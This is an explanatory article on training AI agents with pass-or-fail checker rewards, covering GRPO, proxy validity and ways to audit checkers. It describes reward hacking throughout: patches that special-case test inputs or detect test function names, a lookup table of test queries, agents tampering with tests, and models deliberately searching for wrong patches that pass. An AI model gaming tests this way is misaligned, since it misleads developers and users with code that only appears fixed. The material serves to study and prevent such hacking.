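# Pass-or-fail success labels as reward for AI agents, and how to check that they track the goal

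## How a success label trains an agent

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model by trial and error. The model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In one widely used form, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a computer program assigns a score of 1 for success or 0 for failure by comparing an answer with an answer key or by running a test. Developers use RLVR to train models that solve mathematics problems and to train agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a command line or a search engine.

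Fixing a software bug is a typical task for an agent. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes a bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. With automatic evaluation off, creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 crashed with an error saying that imaginary coordinates are not permitted, although neither number is imaginary. An agent given this bug report has to find the fault and return a patch, which is a set of edits to the code. The attempt counts as a success if the patched code passes a test suite.

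### The training loop

The model being trained is called the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), then picks one at random according to those probabilities. For an agent, the text so far contains the bug report, the commands the model has already written and the computer's output. One complete attempt, from bug report to submitted patch, is called a rollout. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave their coding agent two tools, one for running shell commands and one for replacing text in a file, and let each rollout run for up to 100 turns in its own sandbox.

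The checker is whatever turns a finished rollout into a label. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), it is a script that runs a hidden set of tests on the agent's patched code. Some tests fail on the buggy code and should pass after a repair. Others already pass and should continue to pass, which guards against patches that break something else. Each task also has a reference patch, a known fix, but the agent's patch doesn't have to resemble it. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the simplest form of the resulting reward, which is 1 if the final patch passes the checker and 0 otherwise.

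One round of training then goes like this:

1. The policy makes a group of rollouts on the same task, say eight. They differ because every token is a random draw.
2. The checker marks each final patch 1 or 0.
3. A formula turns the eight labels into eight advantages, numbers that say how strongly to encourage or discourage each rollout.
4. An update to the parameters makes the tokens of rollouts with a positive advantage more probable, and those of rollouts with a negative advantage less so.
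5. The updated policy starts again on further tasks.

A single label at the end is a sparse reward. A rollout may run to a hundred turns and many thousands of tokens but receive only one bit of feedback. Wu and colleagues note that one failed attempt may have located the faulty code while another achieved next to nothing, yet both get 0. The alternative is to place labels along the way. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues (2024) tried both methods on mathematics problems. The first gave one score to the whole answer. The second gave a score at the end of each reasoning step, and a token's advantage was the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that ended at or after it. For the SymPy bug, the agent might receive labels along the way for reproducing the crash or opening the file that contains the faulty check.

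### From a label to an update

A test suite yields a label but no slope. Nobody can calculate how the label would change if one of the model's billions of parameters rose slightly, so ordinary gradient descent has nothing to work with. Policy-gradient methods get round this by differentiating the policy's own probabilities, which do vary smoothly with the parameters. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, gave the basic rule under the name REINFORCE:

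change in a parameter = learning rate × (reward − baseline) × slope of log π(output)

Here π(output) is the probability the policy gave to the output it produced, and the slope is the derivative with respect to the parameter being updated. Following the slope makes that output more likely, and the bracket sets how far to follow it and in which direction. Williams proved that, with one learning rate for all parameters, the average of these updates equals the learning rate times the gradient of expected reward. For tasks that take many steps and end in a single reward, the rule sums the slopes of all the steps and multiplies the total by the same bracket.

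The baseline can be any number that does not depend on the output just produced. Subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged, because the probabilities of all possible outputs sum to 1 and the slopes of their logarithms therefore average to zero. It does change individual updates. For example, a failed rollout has no effect with a baseline of 0 but lowers the probability of its own tokens with a baseline of 0.25.

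Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced, takes its baseline from the other attempts at the same task:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight rollouts on the SymPy bug pass the tests. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. The two positive numbers and the six negative ones cancel. (Software that divides by seven instead of eight when it computes the standard deviation will give +1.62 and −0.54.)

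For 0/1 rewards, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) reduces the formula to √((1 − p)/p) for a success and −√(p/(1 − p)) for a failure, where p is the share of successes. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets +2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If six of the eight succeed, each success gets +0.58 and each failure gets −1.73. The rarer outcome gets the larger weight in absolute value, and a group whose labels all agree gives no training signal.

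Every token of a rollout gets that rollout's advantage. The label doesn't show which of the hundred turns mattered, so training can only sort good turns from bad by comparing rollouts. This is easiest for the first command, because all eight rollouts start from the same text. Suppose three rollouts, including both successes, begin by running the code that crashed, and the other five begin by searching for the error message. The advantages for running the code add up to 1.73 + 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9, so that opening becomes more likely. The advantages for searching add up to five times −0.58, or about −2.9, so that opening becomes less likely, even if searching was a sensible way to start.

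Later in a rollout, the situations differ more, so the comparison is less clear, and bad steps can be rewarded when the rollout succeeds. Liu and colleagues describe how the software around a model often responds to a malformed command with a hint and lets the rollout continue. If the rollout then succeeds, the malformed command gets the same positive advantage as the repair. In their stress test, a run that left such turns unpenalised collapsed by its eleventh pass over the training tasks. A run that gave 0 to rollouts that contained invalid commands or ran out of turns lasted until the forty-second pass.

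Two other techniques limit the updates. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced clipping, which removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction, such as 20%, from its value at the time of sampling. The KL penalty increases as the policy diverges from a reference model, usually an earlier copy of the policy. It uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

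### Where the recipe came from

The update rule comes from REINFORCE, published in 1992 for networks that were tiny by present standards. In 2017, Schulman and colleagues introduced Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which made it practical to take several update steps on the same batch of attempts. They tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. It gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which is trained to predict the reward.

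For a language model, that second network is usually about as large as the policy. In February 2024, Shao and colleagues replaced it with the group average. Their first GRPO run took its rewards from a learned reward model, itself a neural network, rather than from pass-or-fail labels. The reward model scored 64 answers to each question, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

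Later that year, Lambert and colleagues (2024), in *Tulu 3*, kept PPO but replaced the reward model with a verification function, which returned a fixed reward for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They named the method RLVR and applied it to mathematics and to instructions where a program can check whether the model complied. Adding a reward model's scores to the verified reward made results worse on the arithmetic problems where they tried it.

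*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) combined GRPO for the update with fixed rules for the reward, sampling 16 answers per question. During training, its model R1-Zero improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Answers also earned credit for following a set format, so the reward was not purely pass-or-fail. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training, earning the reward in ways that defeat its purpose.

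Researchers then applied the same principle to agents with little change. The *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on code, tool use and search with rewards for the outcome of whole rollouts. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on 3,606 bug-fixing tasks and raised its success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, from 47.4% to 62.0%. They kept the reward and the comparison within a group but left out the division by the standard deviation and the KL penalty, so neither of those two is essential to the method.

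### The label and the intended goal

In this kind of training, the update depends on the label, so it reflects the designer's intended goal only as far as the label captures it. The intended goal is what the designer wants done, whether or not the checker can detect it. For the SymPy bug, one patch passed the tests without achieving that goal. Wang and colleagues traced the crash to a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, its result counted as true for any input, so the check for imaginary coordinates always fired. The developers fixed this by explicitly checking whether the imaginary part is zero. A patch from CodeStory, an automated bug-fixing tool, instead skips the check whenever evaluation is off. This stops the crash, but the faulty condition is still there, and the library now accepts a point whose coordinate really is imaginary, which the developers'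 version still rejects.

If that patch were one of the two successes in the group of eight, it would receive +1.73, the same as a real repair. Such patches do reach training data. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, ran patches from two public training sets alongside the known fixes and had language models review the differences. Among the patches the models judged wrong, one made an exception for the exact path that the test checks. Another was meant to repair a login client, but the client still sent the value that the bug report lists as rejected.

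The usual cause is that the developer wrote the test for a different purpose. A developer who writes a test for a repair already has the repair, as Liu and colleagues observe, and wants to notice if the old bug returns, not to reject every wrong repair that someone else might try. Dan and colleagues set a stricter standard, under which a task is valid only if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. A checker can fall short of that standard by rejecting correct solutions or by accepting wrong ones. The table shows both errors for an invented batch of 100 rollouts, 20 of which meet the intended goal.

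| | Checker marks 1 | Checker marks 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal met (20) | 18 true positives | 2 false negatives |
| Goal not met (80) | 8 false positives | 72 true negatives |

The false-positive rate is the share of true failures that get a 1, here 8/80, or 10%. The false-negative rate is the share of true successes that get a 0, here 2/20, also 10%. Youden's J is 1 minus the sum of these rates, here 0.8. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that marks at random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, uses J because it equals the average reward of a true success (0.9 here) minus that of a true failure (0.1), and the policy has to learn from this difference.

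Precision is the share of 1s that are true successes, here 18 out of 26, or 69%. Nearly a third of the rollouts that training reinforces are wrong, even with an error rate of 10%, because failures are so much more common than successes. On harder tasks, where the policy meets the goal in only 5 rollouts out of 100, the same error rates give a precision of 32%, and most of the reinforcement goes to failures. When the policy meets the goal in 50 rollouts out of 100, precision is 90%. Precision therefore depends on the policy as well as the checker, and the error rates may also change once the policy starts to produce different kinds of answer.

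The most common error depends on the checker. Programs that compare mathematical answers with a key rarely accept a wrong answer, but they often reject correct ones written in a different form, such as "0.5" instead of "1/2". In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, these programs had a precision of at least 0.99 but rejected between 7% and 14% of correct answers on average. Test suites for code tend to make the opposite error and accept incorrect code.

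Which row of the table a result belongs in depends on what the designer wants, and no checker can decide that. Gupta and Joshi note that a correct answer reached through flawed steps is a false positive if the designer wants valid reasoning, but a true success if only the answer matters. Similarly, the SymPy patch could count as a success for someone who only wanted the crash to stop, but not for someone who wanted the library to keep rejecting imaginary coordinates.

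## Deciding what the label must measure and how to measure it

Before writing a checker, the designer has to decide whether success means reaching a final state, reaching it in a particular way, or both. Most checkers for software tasks look only at the final state of the code. Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, points out that such a check can show that a patch passes the tests, but not that the agent produced it by legitimate engineering. An agent that downloads the developers' own fix gets the same passing label as an agent that finds the fault itself. The copied fix is a true success if the designer only wants this bug gone, but not if the designer wants an agent that can repair bugs nobody has fixed yet.

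Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, compared labels for the result with labels for the full solution, using puzzles that have exactly one best solution. In one puzzle, the model must find the longest selection of rows in a numbered list whose values keep rising. For the values 797, 476, 335, 452 and 606, the best selection is rows 3, 4 and 5, and its length is 3. The label can be based on the length alone or on the exact rows. Alam and Rastogi trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO separately on each label, then took its most common answer from 256 attempts at each test problem. The model trained on lengths gave the right length for 58% of problems but the right rows for about 8%. The model trained on exact rows gave the right length for 63% and the right rows for 42%.

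The gap is smaller in their second puzzle, which asks for the largest set of activities that do not overlap. Rewarding only the size of the set raised the share of fully correct schedules from 0.4% to 34%, so a label that checks only the result can also teach some of the method. Rewarding the exact schedule raised the share to 72%.

A label that requires a particular route also has a drawback, which doesn't show up in these puzzles because each was built to have only one solution. A bug usually has many acceptable repairs and many sensible ways to find them, and a label that accepted only one would mark the rest as failures. Forbidding a few routes, such as looking up the published fix, is usually easier than requiring one.

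### Three tests of a proxy

Whatever the designer chooses, the label remains a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. Proxy validity is the degree to which a higher reward means more of the intended goal, including after training has pushed on the reward. It comes down to three tests:

1. The label agrees with the goal on the rollouts that the current policy produces.
2. The agreement survives training.
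3. The label covers the parts of the goal that matter.

The first test needs trusted labels, which are slower or more expensive judgments that the designer keeps out of the reward and compares with the checker's labels. The second needs fresh trusted labels on rollouts from the trained policy. The third partly requires reading the task closely, because a trusted label can have the same gap as the checker. For example, a reviewer who checks only whether the SymPy crash has stopped will accept the faulty patch, as the tests did.

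An invented example shows how a label can pass the first test and fail the second. Suppose an agent does one of three things with a bug report. It can give up, which always gets a 0. It can attempt a real repair, which meets the goal and passes the tests 40% of the time and otherwise does neither. Or it can add a special case for the exact input that the tests use, which always passes and never meets the goal.

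| | Before training | Midway | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up | 28% | 5% | 0% |
| Attempts a repair | 70% | 75% | 10% |
| Special-cases the test | 2% | 20% | 90% |
| Marked 1 | 30% | 50% | 94% |
| Meets the goal | 28% | 30% | 4% |
| Precision | 93% | 60% | 4% |
| Correlation between label and goal | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Before training, the label looks excellent, with a false-positive rate of 3% (2 of 72 failures). But special-casing earns a 1 every time and an honest attempt only 40% of the time, so training makes special-casing more common. The agent achieves the goal slightly more often at first, because it also stops giving up, and then much less often, while the reward keeps rising. The false-positive rate reaches 94% (90 of 96 failures), even though the checker hasn't changed.

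### When it is safe to optimise a proxy

Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way that defeats the intended goal. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward makes this impossible. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. The starting policy and the late policy in the table are such a pair. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

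Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. A plan that beats another on the proxy gains at least 1 point there and loses at most 1 on the uncounted kitchen, so the owner is never worse off. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, though the owner values them at 1 and 2.

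Even the better proxy can fail when a robot's behavior involves chance. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, which is worth 1 on the proxy and 1 to the owner. Another always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times out of ten. It averages 0.9 on the proxy but 1.9 for the owner, so the proxy wrongly ranks it below the first robot.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Expected reward is an average, weighted by how often a policy does each thing, so a policy that can vary its probabilities freely can always trade a small loss on one measure for a larger gain on the other. Among all such policies, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score or rank every policy exactly as the true reward does. Looking only at policies that score close to the maximum does not help. (A language model's parameters cannot set every probability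 independently, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. For limited sets of policies, Skalse and colleagues give examples that go either way.)

A checker can make errors and still rank policies exactly as the goal does. If errors are random and their rates depend only on whether the rollout truly succeeded, the average label equals the false-positive rate plus J times the share of true successes, where J is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With 10% errors of each kind, a policy that meets the goal 20% of the time gets an average reward of 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.26, and one that meets it 40% of the time gets 0.42. For any positive J, a policy that succeeds more often gets a higher average reward, so the checker is unhackable. This guarantee fails when errors also depend on something the policy can choose to do, such as special-casing.

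The definition is also strict, as its authors acknowledge. It counts any reversed pair, even one that training would never reach, so an agent trained on a hackable proxy may never hack it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes might earn less proxy reward and do more good by solving climate change, but it is very unlikely to find that option.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a base policy, such as the model before training. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward when the base policy is acting. Reward hacking occurs when optimising that proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic simulator, a few automated cars drive among human drivers, the true reward is short commutes and the proxy is average speed. The two correlate under ordinary driving. When the researchers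 optimised speed, the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway stayed fast while cars on the ramps waited. The true reward, in thousands, fell from −2.28 under the base policy to −57.38. It also fell below the base policy's level in their other four environments. Most of these were already known cases of reward hacking, so the results show that the definition fits such cases but don't show how common they are.

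By this definition, the midway policy in the table is not hacking, because it meets the goal 30% of the time, up from 28% at the start. But a fifth of its rollouts special-case the test. The definition covers only training that did net harm, so a designer who objects to any special-casing needs a stricter one.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm:

gain in goal ≥ (1/r) × [gain in label − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

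Both gains are in standard deviations under the base policy, and r is the correlation between label and goal under that same policy. The last term, the chi-squared divergence, measures how far behaviour has moved, and it grows quickly when the new policy often does what the base policy rarely did. The bound doesn't apply if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does. In the example, counting successful and failed repairs as separate outcomes, the midway policy has a label gain of 0.44 and a penalty of 0.41. The bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.03, and the actual gain is 0.04. The late policy has a label gain of 1.40 and a penalty of 1.91. The bound allows a loss of up to 0.54, and the actual loss is 0.53. Nearly all of that penalty comes from special-casing, which rose from 2% of rollouts to 90%. Even with a correlation of 0.95, therefore, the bound rules out a loss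 only when the shift in behaviour is moderate.

### Coverage, cost and the design of the task

These theorems take the goal as given, but a designer has to find a signal that captures it and is practical to compute for every rollout. Qwen Team uses three criteria. Scalability is whether the signal is practical to produce at the scale of training. Faithfulness is how much of the user's real intent the signal reflects, including both agreement on current rollouts and coverage. Robustness is whether the signal's judgments hold on varied and adversarial inputs as the policy gets stronger.

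In Qwen Team's assessment, most existing checkers meet two of the three criteria of scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Software tests are scalable and fairly robust but check only a small part of what was intended. Model judges are scalable and faithful but can be exploited. Expert review is faithful and robust but does not scale. This assessment is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement. "Fairly robust" is also relative, since Qwen Team caught agents tampering with tests.

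A task can be badly designed even if its checker is good. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) present an Agentic Benchmark Checklist that covers both outcome validity, which means that a positive result indicates success at the task, and task validity, which means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested. They examined ten benchmarks and found flaws in outcome validity in seven and flaws in task validity in seven.

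Their clearest case is τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse. An agent that returned empty responses passed these tasks without looking anything up. It scored 38%, beating an agent built on GPT-4o. A policy trained on such tasks could get much of the available reward by learning to do nothing.

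The checklist is for benchmarks, but its conditions apply equally to training tasks. One condition is that agents cannot access the right answers. KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, left correct results in the processor's memory, where a submitted program could read them. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows one way to apply the checklist. Its working agent has no access to the held-out test data, and a separate agent computes the score with a standard evaluator instead of code that the working agent wrote.

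### How the kinds of checker compare

| Checker | What it examines | Usual error | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer matching | Final answer, against a key | Rejects correct answers | Unexpected notation or punctuation |
| Software tests | What the code does on chosen inputs | Accepts wrong code | Behaviour that no test exercises |
| Final-state inspection | Files, database or app after the rollout | Varies by task | Incomplete rule for the right state |
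| Model judge | Answer or record of the rollout | Accepts wrong work | Plausible or manipulative text |
| Human marks | Whatever the reviewer inspects | No settled direction | Slips, limited time |
| Majority vote | Match with the policy's other answers | Accepts a popular mistake | Errors that many rollouts share |

These are tendencies. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker's errors are mostly false passes or false failures depends more on what it tests and who built it than on its family.

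*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three widely used answer-matching programs on answers from a strong reasoning model. GPT-4o supplied the trusted labels, which agreed closely with two human reviewers on a sample of 1,000. The programs rejected 5% to 8% of correct answers on one standard mathematics set, 12% to 22% on a harder one, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Typically, the rejected answers were written differently from the key, such as "45°" where the key has π/4, or a formula written out in full where the key has a symbol. Rejections increased with stronger models, which solve problems with more complicated answers, so this error can grow as training improves the model.

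In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 226,000 answers that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. The false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects, can be much lower. For example, if 86 out of 100 answers are correct and a checker rejects 10% of those, it rejects 8.6 correct answers along with the 14 wrong ones, so 38% of its rejections are mistakes. The most common causes of mistaken rejections in the dataset were natural language in the answer, formatting and notation. In their training runs, false negatives affected about 20% of rollouts on average.

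Much of this is easy to repair. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known answers without changing their meaning, so any rejection was an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop after the answer could be enough for a rejection. Real models don't produce all these rewrites equally often, so the percentages are not error rates in training. But they show that the checker's settings matter, since two configurations of the same library disagreed on half of the answer pairs.

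Xin also found an exception to the rule that these programs only reject. One checker allowed a relative error of 0.01%, which is a difference of 1 at 10,000. It therefore rejected every answer that was off by one when the correct value was below 10,000, and accepted every one when the correct value was 10,000 or more. The overall average of 16% does not show this pattern.

Programs that test a mathematical property directly can do better than either rate suggests. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), an expert reviewed 177 outputs of trained models, 101 accepted and 76 rejected, and found no acceptance or rejection caused by a faulty checker. A sample of that size would still have about a one-in-six chance of missing an error that affects one output in a hundred.

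Model judges can recognise that 45° equals π/4, but they accept more wrong answers than rule-based checkers do. Cai, Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of checker on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. According to Gupta and Joshi, the rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. The judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.50. With a policy that succeeds 20% of the time, that judge's precision would be 38%.

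Higher figures for judges often come from testing them on an easy mix of answers. Huang and colleagues found that one small judge had a precision of 95% on all answers to the harder mathematics set, most of which were correct, but only 57% on the answers that the rule-based checker had rejected. They therefore combined the checker with a judge, using the judge only on answers the rules had rejected. On their main training set, this raised the share of correct answers accepted from 93.5% to 96.8% and lowered precision from 99.5% to 98.6%. Training with the combination raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and took about a quarter more time. Another judge was more accurate on fixed answers but failed once a policy trained against it, so accuracy on fixed answers covers only the first test of validity.

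Judges differ widely in the kinds of errors they make. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model checking answers to olympiad problems without outside help caught only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones. Its rejections were almost always right, so its 0s were far more informative than its 1s.

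When an agent operates apps, the record of the rollout often doesn't show the final state. *ProRe* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to take two photos. Neither a judge nor a person may be able to tell from the screenshots alone whether the camera saved them. A check of the phone's state can determine this, but an expert has to write one by hand for every task. ProRe instead sends a second agent to look in the gallery after the rollout, then has a model compare what the two agents found. Across more than 3,000 recorded rollouts, its labels were right 93.7% of the time on average.

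Human marks usually serve as the standard for everything else, but they contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large collection of human judgments on steps of mathematical reasoning.

Majority vote produces labels without an answer key or a reviewer. The policy answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the key, and every rollout that matches it gets a 1. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, only 37% of these keys were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the labels were correct. This can happen because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If 64 rollouts are all wrong and the most common answer appears five times, the other 59 are correctly labeled 0. But the five rollouts labeled 1 are wrong, and training reinforces them. In another run, label accuracy fell from about 80% to 48%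 within about 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

### Reducing scores to 0 or 1

Many checkers can return a graded score, such as the share of tests passed or a judge's rating of 0.7. Cai and colleagues note that many RLVR systems still reduce the score to 0 or 1 to make the checker harder to exploit. Training on a graded score reinforces anything that increases it slightly, such as a confident tone that raises a judge's score from 0.70 to 0.75. With a cut-off at 0.5, the answer gets a 1 with or without the confident tone.

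GRPO amplifies small score differences because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If four of eight rollouts score 0.61 and the other four score 0.60, their advantages are +1 and −1, so a difference that may be noise in the judge affects the update as much as the difference between clear success and clear failure. A cut-off at 0.5 gives all eight rollouts the same label, so there is no update. But no cut-off can remove the reward for special-casing a test, which scores a full 1.

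A pass-or-fail label discards information. A patch that passes nine of ten tests gets the same 0 as one that passes none, and a group containing only near misses gives no signal. With a cut-off of 0.5, answers that a judge scores 0.49 and 0.51 get opposite labels, although their scores are nearly equal. The designer also has to choose the cut-off. Raising it turns some false positives into true negatives, but also some true positives into false negatives.

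The evidence on whether the lost information matters is mixed. Alam and Rastogi compared the all-or-nothing label for exact rows with partial credit for getting the first rows right. Partial credit gave slightly fewer fully correct selections (40% against 42%) but more correct lengths (70% against 63%). On the scheduling puzzle, the two did about equally well. The problems were short, with at most 16 items, so the policy could achieve complete successes.

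When a checker is weak, using its verdicts as a hard cut-off can make results worse. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that added a tool-based checker with a precision of only 25% to 39% to majority-vote training. Results improved for all 15 combinations of model and benchmark when the researchers used the checker's verdicts to give some votes more weight, but results got worse when they used the verdicts to discard answers outright.

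## Testing the checker before training

A designer can find many of a checker's faults before training starts, while they are still cheap to fix. The method is to give the checker work that somebody can judge independently and see whether its labels are right. For software tasks, a full audit has eight steps:

1. Run the reference solution more than once. It should get a 1 every time.
2. Submit nothing. An empty submission should get a 0.
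3. Sample rollouts from the starting policy and let the checker mark them.
4. Check by hand some of the rollouts marked 1 and some of those marked 0.
5. Have a strong model look for wrong solutions that get a 1.
6. Run each of these next to the reference, on the same inputs, to confirm that it behaves differently.
7. Repair the task or drop it.
8. Test the repair.

### The reference and the empty submission

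If the reference solution fails, the fault usually lies in the grading setup. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* describes one reference patch that failed because a data file had lost its original line endings. In another task, a test could not run because the environment lacked a piece of security software. The grading script counted the skipped test as a failure, so no patch could have passed. Repeating the run matters because some tests give different results on the same code. In *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built tasks from recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, and required each reference solution to pass three fresh runs.

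An empty submission can reveal the opposite fault, a checker that passes work that hasn't been done. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs the tests on the unpatched code to find any that already pass and therefore can't show whether a patch repaired it. For agents that talk to customers or operate apps, the equivalent is a do-nothing agent, like the one Zhu and colleagues used to expose the flaw in τ-bench. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a newer tool-use benchmark, an agent that gave one fixed reply passed none of 397 tasks.

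A checker can get both of these runs right and still accept wrong patches. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the reference passes all 642 tasks and an empty patch fails them all. Rajan then attacked 100 of those tasks and got wrong patches past the tests on 23. One patch replaced a query rewriter with a lookup table of the 16 queries that the tests use.

### Hand-checking a sample of rollouts

The rollouts should come from the policy that training will start from, because the checker's precision depends on how often that policy succeeds. Suppose the policy meets the goal in 2% of its rollouts, and the checker has a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10%. In 10,000 rollouts, the checker rewards 180 of the 200 true successes and 490 of the 9,800 failures. Only 180 of the 670 rewarded rollouts, or about 27%, are real successes, even though J looks good at 0.85.

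Removing every false negative would raise the share of rollouts marked 1 that actually succeeded to only 29% (200 of 690). Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to 79% (180 of 229). On hard tasks, the rollouts marked 1 therefore deserve most of the reviewers' time.

A small hand check leaves a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers read 200 accepted rollouts and find 10 wrong, the estimated error rate among accepted rollouts is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 9%. Finding 40 wrong among 800 narrows the interval to between 3.7% and 6.7%. If reviewers find none wrong among 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the common rule of thumb of dividing 3 by the sample size.

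These intervals are valid only if the rollouts are independent, and rollouts of the same task usually aren't. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the checker's errors on eight rollouts of one question had a correlation of 0.53, although shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, 200 rollouts, eight from each of 25 tasks, carry about as much information as 200 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) ≈ 42 independent ones, and the interval around 5% widens to about 1% to 16%. Taking one rollout from each of 200 tasks avoids the problem.

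Reviewers should also judge outputs without seeing the checker's label. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), two annotators judged 200 outputs this way to supplement an automated audit of 1,200. All six false rejections in the larger audit involved equivalent three-dimensional surfaces built from different meshes, so the audit showed what to repair as well as how often the checker failed.

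Random sampling is a poor way to find true successes among rollouts marked 0. In the example above, only 20 of the 9,330 rejected rollouts are true successes. A random sample of 200 would contain none of them about two times in three, even though the checker rejects one true success in ten. Looking where successes are likely, such as among the failures of a much stronger model, is more productive. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* ran four strong agent setups on every task and used a model to judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. In one task, two setups followed the instruction and reported an app's name as "Sample.app". The hidden test expected "Sample" because the reference patch removes the suffix, a step the instruction never mentioned.

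A checker sometimes rejects work that is better than its designer imagined. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in which its model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The customer got a better result, but the evaluation marked the attempt as a failure, and the airline might also call it one.

### Searching for wrong solutions that pass

A hand check covers only what the policy does now. If the policy special-cases a test once in 10,000 rollouts, a sample of 200 will almost certainly miss it, but training may later make it common. A strong model that deliberately looks for such solutions can find them much sooner.

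Rajan used Claude Sonnet 4 to attack the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model saw the bug report, the tests that a repair must pass and the first 30 lines of the known fix. It proposed up to three patches per task that were meant to pass without solving the problem. Of its 127 patches, 25 passed, across 14 tasks.

A patch that passes the tests may be correct, so Rajan compared each one with the reference. A text comparison caught exact copies. For the rest, another model wrote a script that called the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs. Rajan ran the script twice on the reference, discarded inputs whose results varied, and ran it on each patch. On three of the 14 tasks, the only "exploit" was the real fix. That left 11 of 49 tasks, or 22.4%, whose tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference. One such patch gave the corrected behaviour only when it found the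 names of two test functions among the functions currently running.

The first version of Rajan's paper included the three mistaken tasks and reported 28.6%. Gupta and Joshi's survey quotes 28.5%, also from an earlier version. The November 2026 version replaces these figures and adds a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which Rajan ran three times in each setting.

| Attacker | Tasks accepting a patch that differs from the fix | Tasks where the difference shows on an input from the bug report |
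|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
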